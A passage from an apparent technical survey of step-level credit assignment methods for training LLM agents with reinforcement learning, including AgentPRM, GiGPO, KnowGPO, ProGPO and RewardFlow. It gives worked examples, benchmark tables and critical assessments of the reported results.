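AgentPRM (Xi et al.) also avoids fresh rollouts. The policy makes 16 attempts at each task, and the trainer computes labels from the outcomes and the PRM's own current predictions. The calculation starts from temporal differences, which are the changes in prediction from one step to the next, Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁. For the last step, the actual reward R replaces the prediction. The label for step t is the previous prediction plus the difference at step t, plus λ times the next difference, plus λ² times the one after that, and so on. This is generalized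 advantage estimation, the method that PPO uses with its critic. If n steps remain after step t and there is no discounting, the sum simplifies to

Q̂ₜ = (1−λ)(Mₜ + λMₜ₊₁ + … + λⁿ⁻¹Mₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + λⁿR

The label is a weighted average of the PRM's predictions and the outcome. The paper sets λ to 0.95, which gives the outcome a weight of 95% one step before the end, 77% five steps before and 36% twenty steps before. Labels for the early steps of a long attempt therefore depend mostly on the PRM's predictions, which are poor at first and improve with training.

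For example, suppose an agent opens the right product and selects size large, and the purchase fails. If the PRM currently predicts 0.6 after each of the two steps, selecting large gets the label 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and opening the product gets about 0.06. The low label for opening the product is misleading, but other attempts that open the same page and then select medium produce labels close to 1. The PRM is trained on all these attempts, so its prediction for opening the product should settle near the average of their labels.

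The progress part of the loss does not benefit from this averaging in the same way. Subtracting neighbouring labels gives

Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁ = (1−λ)(Q̂ₜ − Mₜ₋₁)

which is only a twentieth of the estimated advantage when λ = 0.95. In the example, selecting large gets a progress label of about −0.03, while its true effect is −0.6. With these labels, the progress part mainly pulls neighbouring predictions closer together. It does seem to help, because performance on the agent tasks dropped when Xi and colleagues removed it. The reason may be that it smooths out noise, rather than that it teaches the PRM what progress is.

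Xi and colleagues compared these labels with rollout labels in the style of Math-Shepherd, using one attempt per task and 16 rollouts from each step. The rollout labels took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, 2.8 times as many on BabyAI (a grid world with doors, keys and boxes) and 1.5 times as many on grade-school mathematics. These ratios are small because the tasks are short. With the same settings, a 50-step task would have a ratio of about 25. The labels that took fewer tokens also gave better results. In the largest search on WebShop, a PRM trained on them reached 76.0%, compared with 70.5% for one trained on rollout labels.

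The compute comparison is more convincing than the accuracy comparison. The rollout method used hard labels, and with 16 rollouts per step, selecting size large would be labeled good in 81% of cases. Averaging the same rollouts would have required no extra rollouts and might have narrowed the accuracy gap. The rollout method also started from one attempt per task instead of 16, so its PRM was trained on less varied data.

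### What the search and training tests measured

The main test uses the PRM to guide a beam search, in which the agent keeps several partial attempts at once. At every step, it samples several actions for each attempt, the PRM scores the results, and only the best-scoring ones continue. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with eight partial attempts and eight actions for each. In TextCraft, the agent has to make Minecraft items by following recipes. The process value model is a simpler PRM trained on labels that copy an attempt's final reward to its steps.

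| Task | Fine-tuned policy without search | Outcome reward model | Process value model | AgentPRM (Xi et al.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, success | 46.0% | 57.0% | 54.5% | 76.0% |
| BabyAI, average reward | 67.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft, success | 29.8% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 56.7% |

The search samples up to 64 actions at each step, so it is fair to compare the three scorers only with each other. AgentPRM (Xi et al.) leads by 19 points on WebShop and 12 on TextCraft. These leads are well beyond what chance would explain on test sets of about 100 tasks. On BabyAI, it scores about the same as the process value model.

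Beam search also needs a separate copy of the environment for each partial attempt, which a live website does not provide. Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents because they cannot list the possible future states of an unpredictable environment.

The abstract of *AgentPRM* (Xi et al.) describes the method as "over 8× more compute-efficient than baselines". This figure refers to compute at run time, not in training, and comes from a best-of-N test, in which the agent completes N attempts at a task and the PRM picks the one whose final step scores highest. AgentPRM needed about an eighth as many attempts as the other scorers to reach the same average performance on the three agent tasks. The other scorers level off or get worse as N grows, so even a small advantage in performance can make this ratio very large.

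Xi and colleagues also used their PRM as the reward in PPO training on BabyAI and TextCraft, where performance improved faster and more steadily than with the other reward models. However, the reward for each attempt was the PRM's score for the final step, so the PRM acted as an outcome reward model. This experiment therefore does not test whether its scores for earlier steps help training. Choudhury's experiments are better evidence on that point because his policy learns directly from scores for individual steps.

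*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), which proposes a way to score steps without a dedicated PRM, argues that earlier PRMs for agents were limited to fairly simple tasks with few turns. This is true of both AgentPRMs, whose tasks were limited to 6 turns on WebShop, 20 on BabyAI and TextCraft, and 30 on ALFWorld. In longer tasks, fewer attempts would share states, and labels from temporal differences would rely more on the PRM's own predictions.

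### Other ways to pay for labels

Tree search uses more computation per label. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) builds a search tree for each of 12,092 tasks from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments. In each of 40 rounds per task, the algorithm picks a promising or rarely visited state, samples up to five next actions, and runs one rollout from each new state. It then updates the average value of every state on the path back to the start. The researchers discard states with fewer than three visits, which leaves about 48,000 for training an 8-billion-parameter scorer.

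That allows up to 200 rollouts per task, or 2.4 million in total, which is about 50 per training example. The actual number was lower because the algorithm merges identical actions and reuses stored rollouts. The scorer was useful beyond its training tasks. When it chose the best of five attempts by a model without agent training, the average score on nine tasks, six of them new to the scorer, rose from 52.7 to 61.5. A scorer trained on only 4,000 states reached 57.6, so much of the benefit may be available with far less computing.

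Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, instead paid annotators to write 20 tasks for each of 50 websites and record themselves completing the tasks, after a three-hour course. Project managers discarded 15% of the data, leaving 851 tasks with 9,473 correct actions. Language models suggested alternatives to each correct action, and filtering rules removed those that might also have been valid. This produced 30,960 incorrect actions. GPT-4o wrote a checklist of subgoals for each task, such as finding the product and applying a filter.

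Web-Shepherd, the resulting PRM, writes its own checklist for a new task. After each proposed action, it estimates the probability that each item is complete, counts an item in progress as half complete, and averages over the checklist. Training took about 16 GPU-hours, so nearly all of the cost was in the data. The checklists may limit where the PRM works. In slides for a 2026 conference, Zhang, Tang and colleagues call them brittle when page layouts change. Kim and colleagues found cases where the PRM's checklist relied on a filter that the site did not have.

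Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, say strong PRMs are costly to train and try to train one without step labels. Their PRM writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts the outcome, but training rewards it only for predicting the outcome correctly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on only 3,200 reasoning traces with known outcomes, and it did well at finding errors in mathematics.

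### Scoring actions before carrying them out

A trained scorer can rate an action that the agent has not taken, which is useful in training when the environment is slow. In the fourth step of Choudhury's cycle, the policy learns from stored states and the PRM's rankings, so that step needs no interaction with the environment.

*Android Coach* (Gan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate phone apps. Waiting for the phone emulator took 1.7 times as long as loading and running the model, so the method gets more training out of each screen the agent reaches. After each batch of attempts, the policy proposes four new actions for every stored screen, without running them in the emulator. A critic scores all four, and each action's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three. The critic learns from fresh attempts after every batch, using both final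 results and the scores of a PRM trained on 20,000 labelled steps.

This method raised a 7-billion-parameter agent from 31.9% to 39.4% on the AndroidLab benchmark, compared with 35.0% for PPO and 34.8% for GRPO with the same training time. Without the PRM, the method reached 37.0%, so the PRM added 2.4 points. It added 2.0 points on a second benchmark, AndroidWorld. These are modest gains for 20,000 labels. The rest of the lead came from scoring several actions per screen with a critic that is updated as the policy changes.

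After training, a PRM can also choose among an agent's possible actions while the agent is working for a user. Kim and colleagues give the example of booking a non-refundable plane ticket. To pick the best of eight finished attempts, an outcome reward model would need the agent to buy eight tickets, while a PRM can compare the candidate actions before the agent buys any. On 165 web tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 23.6% to 34.6% when it proposed five actions at each step and the PRM Web-Shepherd chose one. Kim and colleagues estimate that scoring actions with Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much as scoring them with GPT-4o-mini. They did not test Web-Shepherd as a reward for reinforcement learning because that would have taken too much computing.

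Choosing among responses at run time takes more computation at every step, because the agent has to write several responses and the PRM has to score them all. The benefit can shrink as the policy improves. In Choudhury's experiments, choosing among 16 responses added 10 points after the first iteration but only 3 after the third. A PRM can also make a good agent worse on unfamiliar pages. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) introduces a newer web PRM that guides agents better than Web-Shepherd on average. But on GitLab, a site for managing code, its guidance lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 56% to 41%, probably because GitLab's pages look very different from the consumer websites in the PRM's training data.

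## GiGPO: comparing actions taken from the same state

In AgentPRM (Choudhury), a state includes the whole history, so few states recur and a network must generalize across the rest. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, matches states by what the agent currently sees, such as a web page or the contents of a countertop. Agents see the same pages and rooms many times, so the trainer can directly compare the actions taken there, with no PRM, critic or extra rollouts. The gains are clearest on ALFWorld, where states recur often. Results on other tasks are mixed, and in open-ended search about half of the steps have no other step to be compared with.

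### The algorithm

For each task, training goes through these steps:

1. The policy makes N attempts from the same starting state. Feng and colleagues use N = 8.
2. The trainer scores each attempt against the others, as in GRPO. Every step of the attempt gets this trajectory-level score, A_traj.
3. The trainer stores all the steps in a hash table, which keeps entries with the same key together. The key is the state, so a group G(s) contains every step taken from state s, including repeat visits within one attempt.
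4. For each step, the trainer adds up the rewards from that point on and discounts later ones: Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, with γ = 0.95.
5. Each step's return is compared with its group: A_step = (Rₜ − mean of returns in G(s)) / F. F is either the group's standard deviation or simply 1.
6. The two scores are added, A = A_traj + ω·A_step with ω = 1, and the sum becomes the weight in the usual clipped update.

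Suppose an agent has to buy a certain mug, and success earns a reward of 10, as in the paper's experiments. In attempt 1, the agent searches, opens the wrong mug, goes back to the results, opens the right mug and buys it. In attempt 2, it runs the same search, clicks "Next Page" and never finds the mug. Across both attempts, the agent takes three actions from the results page, and these form a group. Their returns average 6.02, with a standard deviation of 4.28.

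| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Return minus mean | Step-level score | Trajectory-level score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right mug (attempt 1, step 4) | 9.50 | +3.48 | +0.81 | +1 | +1.81 |
| Open the wrong mug (attempt 1, step 2) | 8.57 | +2.55 | +0.60 | +1 | +1.60 |
| Next Page (attempt 2, step 2) | 0 | −6.02 | −1.41 | −1 | −2.41 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the first attempt the same score. GiGPO ranks the right mug above the wrong one and both above "Next Page", the same order as in a similar example by Feng and colleagues. The wrong mug still gets a positive score because the agent recovered from the mistake. It ranks below the right mug only because of the discount, since both clicks would have a return of 10 with γ = 1. Within a single attempt, the method can therefore detect only that an action caused a delay. Detecting that opening the wrong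 mug also lowers the chance of success requires other attempts in which the agent opened it and failed.

### Why the group mean is a value estimate

The actions in a group are samples of what the policy does in that state, so their average discounted return estimates V(s). Each action's own discounted return is a one-sample estimate of Q(s,a). Subtracting the average from it gives an estimate of the action's advantage. PPO with λ = 1 computes the same difference but uses a critic to predict V(s). A critic can also predict values for states it has never seen, whereas the hash table only covers states in the current batch.

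Like labels from a handful of rollouts, these averages are noisy, and the return of a single action is even noisier. A good action followed by an unrelated mistake counts as a failure, so GiGPO can penalize it. Some later methods link shared states into a graph to reduce this problem.

Small groups also distort the score, because the mean includes the action's own return. In a group of n steps, the difference from the mean is (n−1)/n times the difference from the average of the other steps. A group of eight shrinks the score by an eighth, and a group of two halves it. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the shrinkage but exaggerates small differences. In a group of two, the scores are +1 and −1 even if both attempts succeeded and one took just one more step.

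Matching on the current observation can also group steps that are not comparable. Feng and colleagues show a ten-step ALFWorld attempt in which the agent has to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. The agent sees the same description of countertop 1 at step 4, while looking for an egg, and at step 10, while carrying the heated one. If steps are matched on the description alone, both enter the same group, with returns of 7.35 and 10. Going to the next countertop at step 4 then gets a below-average score, even though the agent found the egg there.

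### Results and overhead

Feng and colleagues compared GiGPO with the PPO and GRPO baselines described earlier, using the same models and settings.

| Success rate | PPO with critic | GRPO | GiGPO, F = standard deviation | GiGPO, F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion parameters | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.5% | 56.8% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
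| WebShop, 7 billion parameters | 68.7% | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

The better version of GiGPO beat GRPO by 13 to 14 points on ALFWorld and 9 to 11 on WebShop. These gains are much larger than the spread between runs, which was at most about five points. On Sokoban, using a 3-billion-parameter model that sees images of the puzzle, GiGPO had a success rate of 81.0%, compared with 67.1% for GRPO.

Changes unrelated to step-level credit can help about as much. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, skips groups in which every attempt has the same outcome and lets the probability of good actions rise faster. It reached 66.1% on WebShop with the smaller model, about the same as GiGPO. Combining the two gave 75.0%, so the step-level comparison added about nine points to DAPO's result.

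On ALFWorld, GiGPO added about 0.15% to the computing time of each training iteration. Building the groups took 0.01 seconds and computing the step-level scores took 0.53 seconds, compared with 362.83 seconds for the work that GiGPO shares with GRPO. (The paper reports an increase of less than 0.002%, apparently because the fraction 0.0015 was mislabeled as a percentage.) GiGPO uses the same amount of GPU memory as GRPO because it needs no second network.

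An independent comparison, *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a less consistent benefit. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had first learned to imitate successful attempts. GiGPO reached 81.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 62.4% for GRPO, but was about a point behind GRPO on WebShop (56.6% against 57.7%) and Sokoban (82.7% against 83.9%). When the study filtered out groups with uniform outcomes, as DAPO does, GiGPO's success rate rose to 76.8% on WebShop but fell to 60.6% on ALFWorld. GRPO scored lower on both, at 46.2% and 49.6% respectively. GiGPO's advantage on ALFWorld seems robust, but on WebShop it depends heavily on the rest of the training set-up.

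### When states do not recur

A singleton group contains only one step. In the mug example, the agent visits the wrong mug's page once, so the click that takes it back is a singleton. Its return equals the group mean, so its step-level score is zero. The click still gets the trajectory-level score of +1, but so does every other step in the attempt. If every group is a singleton, GiGPO becomes GRPO, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

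How often this happens depends on the environment. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured group sizes on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing Python code. *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) made similar measurements for search agents, using 55,571 steps from 5,922 attempts at 500 questions. It treated two steps as having the same state if the retrieved texts were very similar, so exact matching would leave even more steps unmatched.

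| Environment | Average steps per group | Share of steps in singleton groups |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | about 5 | 8.1% |
| WebShop | about 5 | 11.9% |
| AppWorld | 2.0 | not given |
| Search questions | 1.7 | 48.2% |

Chen and colleagues instead emphasize that 79.4% of the groups for search were singletons. This is higher than the 48.2% of steps in singleton groups because a singleton group counts as much as a group of 20. On WebShop, 11.9% of steps are in singleton groups and the average group size is five, which implies that roughly 60% of groups are singletons too. The share of steps is the better measure of how much training signal is missing, and it is about four times as high for search as for WebShop.

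GiGPO also had little effect on AppWorld, where Wang and colleagues report success rates of 25.7% for GiGPO and 24.8% for GRPO. This is consistent with the small groups there, but AppWorld is also a much harder benchmark for these models.

Large groups do not guarantee a useful comparison either. Early in training on ALFWorld, more than 20% of groups had ten or more steps. Each task had only eight attempts, so in these groups at least one attempt must have returned to the same state, which Feng and colleagues attribute to invalid actions and loops. By iteration 140, most groups had six to eight steps because the attempts had begun to follow the same route. If all eight attempts take the same action and succeed equally fast, every score in the group is zero.

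### Matching on what the agent has learned

Two search agents can find the same fact through different queries and pages. KnowGPO therefore defines the state by the facts an agent has found. Before training, a language model breaks each question into the simple facts needed to answer it, then fills in the names using the known answer and one successful attempt. During training, another model reads the retrieved text after each search and marks which facts it supports. Two steps belong to the same group if the agent had found the same set of facts before each one.

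This reduced singletons from 79.4% to 19.0% of groups, and from 48.2% to 2.2% of steps. It also separated steps that only looked alike. In one case, two steps had retrieved nearly identical text, but one agent had established none of the 12 necessary facts and the other had established eight.

KnowGPO also replaces the discounted return with the number of new facts a step establishes. Chen and colleagues tested the two changes separately with an 8-billion-parameter model on four sets of search questions. The last column is the average of the four scores.

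| Method | Xbench 2505 | Xbench 2510 | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0% | 34.0% | 32.9% | 35.0% | 37.0% |
| GiGPO | 44.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% | 35.0% | 37.8% |
| Groups based on facts, discounted returns | 45.0% | 35.0% | 32.8% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| GRPO plus a reward for new facts, no groups | 47.0% | 34.0% | 34.6% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| KnowGPO (groups and reward for new facts) | 48.0% | 36.0% | 38.8% | 40.2% | 40.8% |

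With discounted returns, removing most of the singletons did not raise the average above GiGPO's, probably because the new groups contain many steps from the same attempt. Groups with at least two steps averaged 21 steps from fewer than five attempts, since an agent stays in the same state until it finds something new. Within one attempt, the returns of those steps differ only by the discount. A reward that counts new facts identifies the search that made progress, and using the groups with that reward adds 2.4 points over the reward alone.

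To get this improvement, KnowGPO needs a known answer and a successful attempt for every question, and a model has to check every step. The checking took 356 seconds per iteration, about a tenth as long as the rest of training. It ran alongside the next batch of attempts, so it used extra compute but did not delay training. KnowGPO also works only on tasks that can be broken down into a list of facts, which rules out many kinds of agent work.

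### Filling the gaps and changing the weights

Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, propose ProGPO, which compares actions from the same state only if the agent's recent observations also match. This would separate many cases like the two visits to the countertop. The stricter rule leaves 33.7% of steps on WebShop and 44.5% on ALFWorld with no signal, because they are either alone in their group or in a group where all the returns are equal.

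ProGPO fills the gaps by adding the estimated change in value, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Each value is an average of returns from matching states. The averages combine shorter and longer histories, giving more weight to those with many samples and consistent returns. If a state has too few matches, ProGPO also uses states whose internal activations in the policy are similar. A singleton can receive credit if there are usable value estimates for the states before and after it.

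In reruns with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProGPO reached 90.1% on ALFWorld and 71.5% on WebShop, compared with 85.5% and 67.6% for GiGPO. ProGPO left fewer steps without a step-level signal than GiGPO did, but 22.3% of WebShop steps and 33.1% of ALFWorld steps still had none. Like GiGPO, ProGPO depends on states recurring somewhere in the batch.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead changes how much the step-level score counts. The method, GACA, keeps GiGPO's groups and computes

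A = (1 − λₜ)·A_traj + λₜ·A_step, with λₜ = min(0.5 + 0.25cₜ, 1)

Here cₜ measures how improbable the agent's response was, relative to the average response in the same attempt. An improbable response suggests that the policy was choosing between different actions, so GACA gives more weight to the comparison between those actions. For singletons, GACA compares the step's return with the returns of all steps from attempts at the same task. The additional calculations take 0.09 seconds per iteration, and each iteration takes about 372 seconds.

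On ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 85.9% using only the trajectory-level score and 84.6% using only the step-level score. An equal mix raised it to 93.1%, and GACA's variable weights raised it to 96.9%. The benefit of combining the scores is large, but the further 3.8 points from varying the weights are less certain, because the main result comes from a single training run and the researchers selected the checkpoint with the best validation score. When they shuffled the weights among the steps of each attempt, success fell to 88.5%, which supports the idea that it matters which steps get more weight.

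## RewardFlow: measuring each state's distance to success

GiGPO scores each action by how its own attempt ended, even if the action led to a state from which another attempt succeeded. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) found that, early in training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress on the task, while about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

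*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines all the attempts at a task into one map of states and measures how far each state is from a successful end. An action earns credit for moving closer to success, regardless of what happened later in that attempt. (A different Feng led the work on GiGPO.) The method, first published in March 2026 and since revised, needs no trained scorer and adds about two seconds to each training iteration. It had a higher success rate than GiGPO in all the main comparisons, but on three of four tests the lead shrank a lot when both methods had a larger training budget.

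### From attempts to distances

For each task, RewardFlow goes through these steps:

1. The policy makes eight attempts, or five for search questions.
2. The trainer rewrites the states in a standard form and drops invalid actions, such as a command that the environment answers with "Nothing happens."
3. It merges identical states from all the attempts into the nodes of a directed graph. Each remaining action becomes an arrow from the state where the agent took it to the state that followed.
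4. Starting from the successful ends, it searches backward along the arrows. It first finds every state one action away from success, then every state two actions away, and so on. This is a breadth-first search, and it gives each state s its shortest distance to success, d(s).
5. Each state gets a potential, Φ(s) = γ^d(s), with γ = 0.9. A successful end has a potential of 1, a state two actions away has 0.81, and a state with no observed path to success has 0.
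6. Each action's reward is the change in potential it caused: r̃ₜ = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ).
7. The trainer compares this reward with those of the other actions taken from the same state: A_action = (r̃ₜ − mean) / std. An action with nothing to be compared with gets zero.
8. The final weight is A = A_action + A_traj, where A_traj is GRPO's score for the whole attempt.

A path in the graph can combine parts of different attempts. If one agent reaches the right product page quickly but buys the wrong size, and another reaches the same page slowly but buys the right size, the graph contains a short successful route that neither agent took.

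### Potential-based reward shaping

The older proof about rewarding changes in value, which Schulman and colleagues cite, is by Ng, Harada and Russell. They showed in 1999 that a trainer can add a reward of the form

F(s,s′) = γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)

to the environment's own reward without changing which policy is best, for any function Ψ of the state. When the trainer discounts these extra rewards and adds them up over an attempt of T steps, the terms in the middle cancel:

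Σₜ γᵗF(sₜ,sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΨ(s_T) − Ψ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Ψ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions don't affect this term, so it doesn't change how policies rank.

RewardFlow's reward leaves out the γ, and its successful final states have a potential of 1 instead of 0. The rewards in an attempt therefore add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is 1 − Φ(s₀) if the attempt succeeds and −Φ(s₀) if it ends in a state with no path to success. These totals differ by 1, as the outcome rewards do. The rewards around a loop add up to 0. An attempt that runs out of time in a promising state still gets partial credit.

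The 1999 proof does not cover RewardFlow's update, because the trainer never adds these rewards up. It compares each one with the rewards of other actions from the same state. Those actions all start from the same potential, Φ(sₜ), so subtracting the mean removes it. A valid action's score therefore depends only on how its next state's potential compares with those of the other next states. The link to reward shaping explains where the reward came from, but does not guarantee anything about the trained policy.

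GraphGPO, a method by Cheng, He and colleagues, computes nearly the same score, also using the shortest distance to success. It differs mainly in how it treats states with no observed path to success. It gives them a distance one greater than the largest in the graph, because a harsher penalty might discourage exploration. Their proof that actions leading closer to success score higher assumes that the environment always responds to an action in the same way.

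### One state, two attempts

The RewardFlow paper uses two attempts that pass through the same state to show how its method differs from GiGPO. In a shopping version of the example, state A is a page of search results, B is the second page of results, and C is the page for the right shirt.

- The first agent opens the shirt from the first page (action a, A → C), then orders the wrong size (action b), and fails.
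- The second agent goes to the next page (action c, A → B), opens the same shirt there (action d, B → C), then orders the right size (action e), and succeeds.

The table uses γ = 0.9 and a final reward of 1 for both methods. State C is one action from success, so Φ(C) = 0.9. State B is two actions away, through C, so Φ(B) = 0.81. State A is also two actions away because the graph joins the first agent's action a to the second agent's action e, so Φ(A) = 0.81.

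| Action | Outcome of its attempt | GiGPO: return | GiGPO: return minus mean | RewardFlow: change in potential | RewardFlow: change minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (A → C) | failure | 0 | −0.405 | +0.09 | +0.045 |
| c (A → B) | success | 0.81 | +0.405 | 0 | −0.045 |
| d (B → C) | success | 0.9 | 0 | +0.09 | 0 |
| b (C → failure) | failure | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| e (C → success) | success | 1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

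Both methods correctly score e above b, but they score a and c differently. GiGPO penalizes opening the shirt directly because the agent later ordered the wrong size, whereas RewardFlow rewards it because the second attempt shows that success was one action away. Neither method gives d any step-level credit because there is nothing to compare it with.

The final weights are less favourable to action a than the table suggests. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, a's step-level score is +1 with RewardFlow and −1 with GiGPO. The score for the whole attempt is −1 with both methods, because a's attempt failed and the other succeeded. The total for a is therefore −2 with GiGPO and 0 with RewardFlow, so RewardFlow's update neither discourages nor encourages this good action. The total would be positive in a group where success is rarer. If two of eight attempts succeed, a failed attempt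 scores −0.58, so an action with a step-level score of +1 totals +0.42.

GiGPO could also rank these actions correctly with more attempts, because some of the agents that opened the shirt directly would go on to order the right size. RewardFlow can rank them correctly with fewer attempts.

### Results with a small training budget

Feng, Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for 100 iterations on ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, with 16 tasks per iteration. Each attempt was limited to 25 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop and Sokoban. The table gives success rates from the first version of the paper.

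| Environment and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | RewardFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 50.0% | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion | 56.2% | 64.8% | 78.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 75.0% | 82.8% | 89.8% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 42.2% | 55.5% | 60.9% |
| WebShop, 3 billion | 53.9% | 59.4% | 60.9% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 70.3% | 72.7% | 73.4% |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 26.6% | 21.9% | 49.2% |
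| Sokoban, 7 billion | 23.4% | 34.4% | 62.4% |

(The paper lists GRPO's success rate in the sixth row as 84.8% and its average task score as 70.3. These must be swapped, since every success earns the full score of 100.)

RewardFlow's gains are largest on Sokoban and smallest on WebShop, where it beats GiGPO by less than two points in two of three comparisons. The revised paper averages three evaluations of each trained model, and its ALFWorld figures are somewhat lower. With the smallest model, RewardFlow reached 62.8% and GiGPO 50.8%.

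On search questions, average accuracy over seven datasets was 44.3% for RewardFlow and 42.1% for GiGPO with the 3-billion-parameter model, and 49.1% and 47.2% with the larger one. Different queries rarely return identical text, so the trainer merged retrieved texts if their similarity exceeded 0.9. This merging seems to have contributed little, because accuracy with the smaller model was still 44.2% at a threshold of 1.0, which merges almost nothing. The graphs are also tiny, since five attempts of at most four steps contain at most 20 actions. The gain of about two points over GiGPO may therefore have little to do with joining paths from different attempts.

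Some of RewardFlow's lead on ALFWorld comes from how it prepares the data. To measure how much, Feng, Han and colleagues gave GiGPO the same rewritten states and filter for invalid actions. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model for 150 iterations with each method.

| Method | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| GiGPO | 75.2% |
| GiGPO with RewardFlow's states and filter | 78.6% |
| RewardFlow | 82.8% |

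Of the 7.6-point lead, 3.4 points come from the preparation and 4.2 from the graph. This is the paper's most useful experiment because it isolates the effect of the graph, which distinguishes RewardFlow from GiGPO. However, 4.2 points is five or six of the 128 test tasks, and each row comes from one training run.

The error bars for these three results, between 0.7 and 1.8 points, do not resolve that doubt. They show how much the score varied when the researchers evaluated the same trained model three times. They leave out the variation between training runs, which reached about five points in GiGPO's original experiments. In another test, RewardFlow led GiGPO by 13.3 points with four attempts per task, 1.5 with six and 12.0 with eight. There is no obvious reason why six attempts would be different, so the small lead there probably reflects chance. The gap between it and the other two leads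 hints at how much training runs vary here.

Building the graph and computing the rewards took only 1.47 to 2.39 seconds per training iteration, depending on the environment. A whole iteration on ALFWorld took about 320 seconds with the smallest model. ALFWorld graphs averaged 29 states and 56 actions, and the time for the backward search grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

### What happens with more training

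Feng, Han and colleagues also compared the two methods under the larger budget that GiGPO's developers used. ALFWorld and WebShop training ran for 150 iterations, and ALFWorld attempts could last up to 50 steps. Sokoban training ran for 200 iterations, with 32 tasks per iteration. The table's small-budget figures in the second and fourth rows come from the first version of the paper, and the others come from the revision.

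| Environment and model size | GiGPO, small budget | RewardFlow, small budget | Lead | GiGPO, large budget | RewardFlow, large budget | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 50.8% | 62.8% | 12.0 | 74.2% | 76.8% | 2.6 |
| ALFWorld, 3 billion | 64.8% | 78.9% | 14.1 | 75.2% | 82.8% | 7.6 |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 19.8% | 49.5% | 29.7 | 78.4% | 81.8% | 3.4 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 55.5% | 60.9% | 5.4 | 60.2% | 66.9% | 6.7 |

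RewardFlow stays ahead in all four comparisons, but its lead shrinks sharply in the first three. On Sokoban, the number of tasks per iteration seems to matter more than the number of iterations. When the researchers extended the small-budget runs to 200 iterations, still with 16 tasks per iteration, RewardFlow reached 70.3% and GiGPO 33.6%. With 32 tasks per iteration, GiGPO more than doubled its success rate and nearly caught up.

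These results suggest that RewardFlow helps an agent learn more from a limited number of attempts. This is useful because running the agent takes far more time than computing the credit. The evidence that RewardFlow produces a better final agent is much weaker. A developer who can run the larger number of attempts can expect a gain of a few points over GiGPO, and on ALFWorld some of that gain comes from how the data was prepared.

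The smaller lead also does not show that the two methods would end up equal. Success rates were below 83% in every case, so either method had room to improve, and the WebShop lead did not shrink.

GiGPO's scores in these reruns are lower than its published scores, as Feng, Han and colleagues acknowledge. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO's published scores of 86.7% on ALFWorld and 67.4% on WebShop are both higher than RewardFlow's scores with the larger budget. The two papers ran different experiments, and a difference in software or settings could lower the scores of both methods, so this comparison doesn't show that GiGPO is better. It does leave open whether RewardFlow would keep its lead in a set-up where GiGPO matched its published scores.

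### When the shortest path is too optimistic

A state's potential reflects the best outcome observed after it, while its value averages over all outcomes, so the two can differ greatly. Suppose that from page G, one attempt in ten succeeds on the next action and the others fail, while from page H, every attempt succeeds in three actions. The value of G is 0.1 and the value of H is 1. But if even one sampled attempt succeeds from G, its potential is 0.9, while H's is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so RewardFlow gives more credit for going to G than for going to H.

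This error becomes more likely as more attempts reach page G. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 34% with four attempts and 57% with eight, so with eight the step-level score favours the worse page more than half the time. Math-Shepherd's hard labels had the same weakness.

How much this matters depends on whether success came from the agent's choices or from chance in the environment. In ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, the environment always responds to an action the same way. If one agent in ten succeeds from page G, it must have chosen a better action than the others. The policy can learn to choose that action every time, and then G really is the better page. In live search, the success may have depended on an unusually good set of results that the agent cannot reproduce, in which case training will keep steering it toward G. The score for the whole attempt counteracts this,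 since most attempts that go through G fail.

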